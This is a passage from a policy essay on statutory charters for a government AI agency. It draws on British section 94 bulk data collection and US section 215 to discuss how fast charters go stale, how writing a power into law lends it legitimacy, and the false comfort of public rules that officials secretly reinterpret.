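British experience is a partial answer to this objection. Parliament added only one main function to MI5's list between 1989 and 2016, although communications technology changed almost completely. A function such as protecting the country from espionage does not depend on how spies communicate. The open wording of section 94 was flexible, but it also let ministers turn a power over billing records into one over internet data without asking Parliament.

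However, MI5's list lasted partly because "national security" covers so much. A list narrow enough to restrain an AI agency would need more frequent changes. Limits on particular methods would need the most, because a rule written for models that answer questions may not suit ones that command drones. Congress could put the agency's functions in a statute and leave detailed limits to published regulations, which agencies can revise faster. Legislators could amend the statute in the annual defense and intelligence bills, though Forethought argues that they will need more technical expertise to keep such rules current. An emergency clause could cover the most urgent cases. Some delay would remain and could occasionally do real harm.

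### Making contested powers legitimate

The opponents of section 94 won their lawsuit but had some reason to feel worse off afterward. The tribunal held that the agencies had broken the law for years, but also that the same collection met the Convention's requirement of a clear legal basis from the day the government admitted it. Parliament then wrote the power into the 2016 act, and the High Court rejected a challenge to that act's bulk powers (Singh and Holgate 2019). Critics of the American charter bill of 1978 had feared a similar result.

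Yet critics could not contest the power until they knew it existed. Publication allowed them to bring a legal challenge, which they pursued beyond the first ruling. As White (2017) explains, the European Union's Court of Justice held in December 2016, in other cases, that blanket retention of communications data was incompatible with EU law. In September 2017 the tribunal considered what this meant for section 94 and referred the question to the EU court. That court ruled in October 2020 that EU law did not let a government make companies hand over such data indiscriminately. Britain left the EU's legal system less than three months later, which limited the victory.

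The objection is more convincing for powers that an agency does not yet have. A charter bill would encourage officials to ask for every function they might someday want, and lawmakers who know little about AI might grant them all. Once the functions were in a statute, opponents would find it hard to call them illegitimate. Congress could reduce this risk by listing only what an agency already does and can justify, and requiring it to seek approval for anything new. An expiry date would force supporters of a function to defend it again.

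### False comfort

A charter can also mislead people more than having no charter would. Readers of the 2000 act would have thought they knew how British agencies obtained telephone records, and Americans who had read section 215 thought they knew which records the FBI could request. People who know that an agency has no public rules may watch it more closely than people who trust rules that officials have secretly reinterpreted.

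Congress could require agencies to publish every binding interpretation of a charter, but officials who are willing to evade a limit may evade that duty too. Although no wording fully solves this, a public text gives judges and journalists something to hold officials to once the practice comes out. The Second Circuit could compare the telephone records program with the word "relevant", and the British tribunal could ask whether anything in the published law would have warned people about the feeds. If the agencies had worked entirely under secret directives, the courts would have had much less to compare their conduct with.

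That help can arrive very late. The British public waited 17 years to learn how ministers used section 94. A charter would be less misleading if it stated that secret instructions existed under it, and if the government regularly published their number and which outside body had read them. Readers would then know that the public text was not the whole mandate and whom to question about the rest.
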